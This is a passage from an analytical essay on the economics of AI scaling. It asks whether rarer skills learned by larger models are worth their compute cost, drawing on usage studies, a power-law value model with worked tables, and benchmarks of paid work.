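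A large enough network can learn rare facts from enough text, but no amount of scaling on the same kind of text will teach it a tacit skill that no text demonstrates. Much craft knowledge is partly captured in text. For example, a mechanic can't fully describe the sound of a failing bearing, but repair forums contain thousands of attempts to describe it.

Developers can also pay experts for examples of skills that are rare in ordinary text, and an industry has grown up to supply them. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid these experts more than $85 an hour on average. That is well above the average American wage, so developers evidently consider some of these skills valuable.

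These payments, though, don't show that rare skills are valuable in general. Developers choose which skills to buy, and they hire doctors, lawyers and programmers rather than people who know obscure football trivia. An expert's hourly rate also depends on what the expert could earn elsewhere, so it shows only the minimum a developer expects to gain.

The market for expert data also limits how much a developer should spend on a larger model to gain a valuable skill. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples of a skill, and an expert takes two hours to write each one. (Both numbers are invented.) At $85 an hour, the examples would cost $170,000. Even if the skill is worth $10 million, the developer shouldn't spend more than about $170,000 on extra pretraining to get it. Scale is worth paying for mainly when there are too many valuable skills to buy one by one, when nobody knows in advance which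 ones customers will want, or when experts can't explain what they do.

### Who notices the later gains?

Michaud has suggested that as models learn increasingly rare things, specialists notice the improvement but most users may not. For example, a chemist might find that a new model finally gets an unusual reaction right, while someone using it to write party invitations would see no difference.

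Data on what people ask ChatGPT are consistent with this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and writing and requests for information made up about 24% each. Over the whole period, 10.2% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% for help with programming and 3% for mathematical calculations.

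Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work-related messages. Two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied, for example by correcting or translating it. Making an email more polite takes few rare skills, so a model with many more of them would do it about as well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same title, found a similar mix of topics in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with slightly more writing and requests for information and less technical help.

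But topics are a crude measure of rarity. A request for help mending a boiler counts as practical guidance whether the boiler is a bestseller or was discontinued in 1988. Usage also depends on what language models can already do, because people stop asking for things that a model gets wrong, so message counts can't measure how much people would want a skill that no model has learned yet.

The number of messages also doesn't measure their value, since one question about a contract can be worth more than a thousand greetings. In June 2025, 27% of the messages were related to paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. The other 73% had value too. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI benefited American consumers by at least $97 billion in 2024, beyond what they paid for it.

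The measured share of use that goes to programming also depends heavily on the source of the data. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages about programming with the 33% of work-related Claude conversations about it in an earlier Anthropic study. Some of the gap arises because the Claude figure excludes conversations unrelated to work. ChatGPT's figures also omit some of its best-paid uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the programming agent Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

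### Do better-paid tasks use more AI?

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring value, because the company matches conversations to occupations with known wages. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared work-related conversations by the pay of the matching occupation. A typical conversation in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

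About 44% of this relationship arose because tasks in better-paid occupations call for different outputs, such as working apps, which take a lot of text to produce. The relationship also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

The number of tokens a model uses doesn't measure how valuable rare skills are. If a pharmacist asks whether two uncommon drugs interact, the answer may be a very rare fact in the training text, but it takes only one sentence to give. Building an ordinary website takes thousands of lines of code, even though the skills involved are very common. The token count measures how much computation the model used to answer, not how much training it took to learn what the answer required.

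Programmers use Opus, Anthropic's more capable and more expensive line of models, more often than other customers do. It handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, compared with 10% of conversations in its chat app and its office assistant, Cowork. This may be because programmers notice improvements that most people don't. But they may instead give their models longer tasks or have subscriptions that include more use of Opus, and Opus may differ from the cheaper models in much more than pretraining.

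Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of use in Claude's chat app in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. As people used Claude for a wider range of tasks, the average wage for the matching occupations fell slightly. Some programming was also moving from the chat app to automated systems, which would lower the average by itself. Still, these figures don't support the idea that less common uses are generally better paid.

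### How much would rarer skills have to be worth?

A calculation shows what is at stake. It uses the simplest version of the quantization model, in which later skills are rarer but no harder, with α at 0.34 as before. Suppose that the total value of a skill, counting everyone who uses it in a year, depends on its use frequency p as

value = c × p^g

where c is a constant and g describes how quickly value falls as skills become rarer. If g is 1, a skill that is ten times rarer is worth a tenth as much. If g is 0, rarity makes no difference to total value, so each use of the rarer skill is worth more. If g is negative, rarer skills are worth more in total.

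The use frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−1.34, so its value is proportional to k^(−1.34g). In the earlier worked example, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the number of skills by about 2.7. Adding up the values of the new skills at each step shows that

value added by one tenfold increase / value added by the previous one = 2.7^(1 − 1.34g)

If the first tenfold increase adds 100 units of value, later ones add these amounts:

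| g | Total value of a skill ten times rarer | First increase | Second increase | Third increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% as much | 100 | 72 | 51 |
| About 0.75 | 18% as much | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 32% as much | 100 | 138 | 191 |
| 0 | The same | 100 | 268 | 716 |

When g is 1, value follows the loss exactly. Each tenfold increase adds 72% as much value as the one before. The skills beyond the first 1,000 account for 7.9% of tokens and therefore only 7.9% of the total value, so even an infinitely large model would be little more useful than the starting one. When g is 0, the loss curve flattens the same way, but each tenfold increase adds about 2.7 times as much value as the last.

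Gains stay constant when g = 1/(1+α), or about 0.75. If work called for skills as often as text does, each use of a skill ten times rarer would have to be worth about 1.8 times as much to keep gains constant. That isn't a large premium, so the flattening loss curve is weak evidence that progress is becoming less valuable.

The dividing line depends on α, which is uncertain. Xu and colleagues' two estimates of α, 0.135 and 0.496, would put the line at 0.88 and 0.67 respectively. The line doesn't depend on how fast the number of skills grows with compute, because at the line every doubling of the number of skills adds the same value.

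The table leaves out costs. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so if each adds the same value, the value per unit of new compute falls tenfold each time. For the added value to grow as fast as compute, g would have to be −1, meaning that a skill ten times rarer was worth ten times as much in total. For any higher g, the next increase will eventually not be worth its cost, unless compute keeps getting cheaper. That could take many increases if the first ones are worth vastly more than they cost.

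The true relationship is also unlikely to be an exact power law. The skills at any given frequency include both trivia and medical diagnosis, so g describes only the average. A developer who adds training text about the valuable skills can do better than a prediction based on that average.

### What evidence would fix g?

The exponent g combines how often people need a skill at work with how much they gain each time. Suppose one skill is 100 times rarer in text than another, comes up a tenth as often at work, and is worth twice as much per use. Its total value is then a fifth of the other's, which makes g about 0.35. Estimating g requires both usage data and wages.

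Researchers could estimate g in four steps:

1. Take a list of things people do at work. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has 2,087 detailed work activities, according to Chatterji and colleagues.
2. Estimate how often the skills behind each activity help predict a large, openly available collection of training text.
3. Estimate how much employers spend on each activity in total, by multiplying hours worked by hourly pay.
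4. Plot total spending against frequency, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope is an estimate of g.

The second step would be the hardest because uses of a procedure are hard to count. The third step has to use total spending because hourly pay can be misleading. If a few hundred specialists earn $500 an hour for a skill that employers need for only ten hours a year each, the skill may be worth less in total than one that millions of workers use all day for $20 an hour.

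No published study seems to relate pay to how often a job's tasks appear in training text. Autor and Thompson's work on expertise probably comes closest. They measured how much expertise a task requires by how rare the words in its official description are in general use, on the theory that describing specialised work requires specialised words. Occupations whose descriptions used rarer words tended to pay more.

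That suggests hourly pay rises with at least one kind of rarity in text, which would tend to make g less than 1. But the measure concerns job descriptions, not the skills themselves. "Phlebotomist" is a rare word, yet web pages on how to take a blood sample are easy to find. The measure also omits the amount of each kind of work, so it can't be used to tell whether g is above or below 0.75.

An experiment with customers would be more direct. A developer could train two models that differ only in pretraining compute and let customers try them without knowing which was which. The developer could then measure the value of the gains from the extra compute by how much customers in different occupations would pay to switch to the larger model. Adding a third, still larger model would show whether those gains were growing or shrinking. Developers may well have run such tests privately, but none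 seems to have published one.

### Tests on paid work

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in autumn 2025, measures how well AI systems do work that people do for a living. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. In December, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

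The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Manus, the best agent when the index was released, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of them. Far more capable models have appeared since both tests came out, so these results reflect what AI could do in late 2025.

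The difference between the two sets of scores is still informative. A GDPval task comes with its instructions and most of the relevant documents, and usually ends in a single report, spreadsheet or presentation. A freelance project may need several kinds of software and files that fit together, and someone has to look at the result to catch errors such as a roof at the wrong angle. People do much of this by eye, without writing about it, so some of the missing skills were plausibly rare in text. But agents also failed for more ordinary reasons, such as leaving work incomplete or delivering damaged files. Neither test recorded how often the skills involved appear in training text, so neither can be used to estimate g.

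### Can one missing skill spoil a whole job?

The calculation of g adds up the values of skills as if each skill's value were independent of the others. But real jobs need many skills together. For example, a client can't use a building plan that breaks fire regulations, even if the rest is perfect. If a model's other skills become useful only once it learns a rare one, that rare skill could be worth far more than its frequency suggests.

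To see how much this matters, suppose g is 1, so that later gains ought to shrink. Suppose also that jobs need skills as often as text does, independently of one another, and that a model must have every skill a job needs. In the earlier example, a skill needed at random was missing from the starting model 7.93% of the time, so the model could do a job requiring 20 skills with probability (1 − 0.0793)^20, or about 19%. Larger models would do better:

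| Training compute | Jobs that need 1 skill | Jobs that need 20 skills | Jobs that need 50 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 92% | 19% | 2% |
| 10 times | 94% | 31% | 5% |
| 100 times | 96% | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 97% | 55% | 23% |

For jobs that need 20 skills, each tenfold increase adds about 12 percentage points, so the gains hardly shrink over this range. For jobs that need 50 skills, the gains grow from about 4 points to 7 and then 10. The gains must shrink eventually, since no model can do more than 100% of jobs, but the objection is right that later skills can be worth much more together than separately.

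How well the table describes real jobs depends on why models fail. A reader commenting on an Interconnects essay suggested that if a model gets 1% of steps wrong, the errors might be random, come from many unrelated gaps in its knowledge, or come from a single gap that affects many tasks. The table describes the case of many unrelated gaps, where developers would struggle to fill each one separately and a larger model would help most. If a single gap causes the errors, teaching the model that one skill would be much cheaper than training a larger one.

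The calculation also treats an almost finished job as worthless, though a person can often finish it. If a plan is worth $1,000 and an architect charges $50 to correct the fire exits, a model that knew the fire regulations would save the client only $50, because most of the plan's value came from more common skills that models learned earlier.

Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude can handle longer tasks when people can correct it. According to The Decoder, the company estimated that Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours when software sent the requests automatically, and on tasks of about 19 hours when people talked with Claude and could correct it. The two groups probably brought different tasks, so the corrections probably don't explain the whole gap. The data are from November 2025, and newer models may do better in both settings.

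Anthropic also estimated how much AI would raise annual productivity growth in the United States if it couldn't speed up some essential parts of a job. Allowing for these bottlenecks lowered the forecast from 1.0–1.2 percentage points to 0.6–0.8, a reduction of between a third and two fifths.

Human help also takes time, because someone has to find a mistake before correcting it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. An architect will probably notice a missing fire exit, but a client who uses a model to avoid hiring an architect may not. A model's rare skill is therefore worth most when nobody with that skill will check its work.
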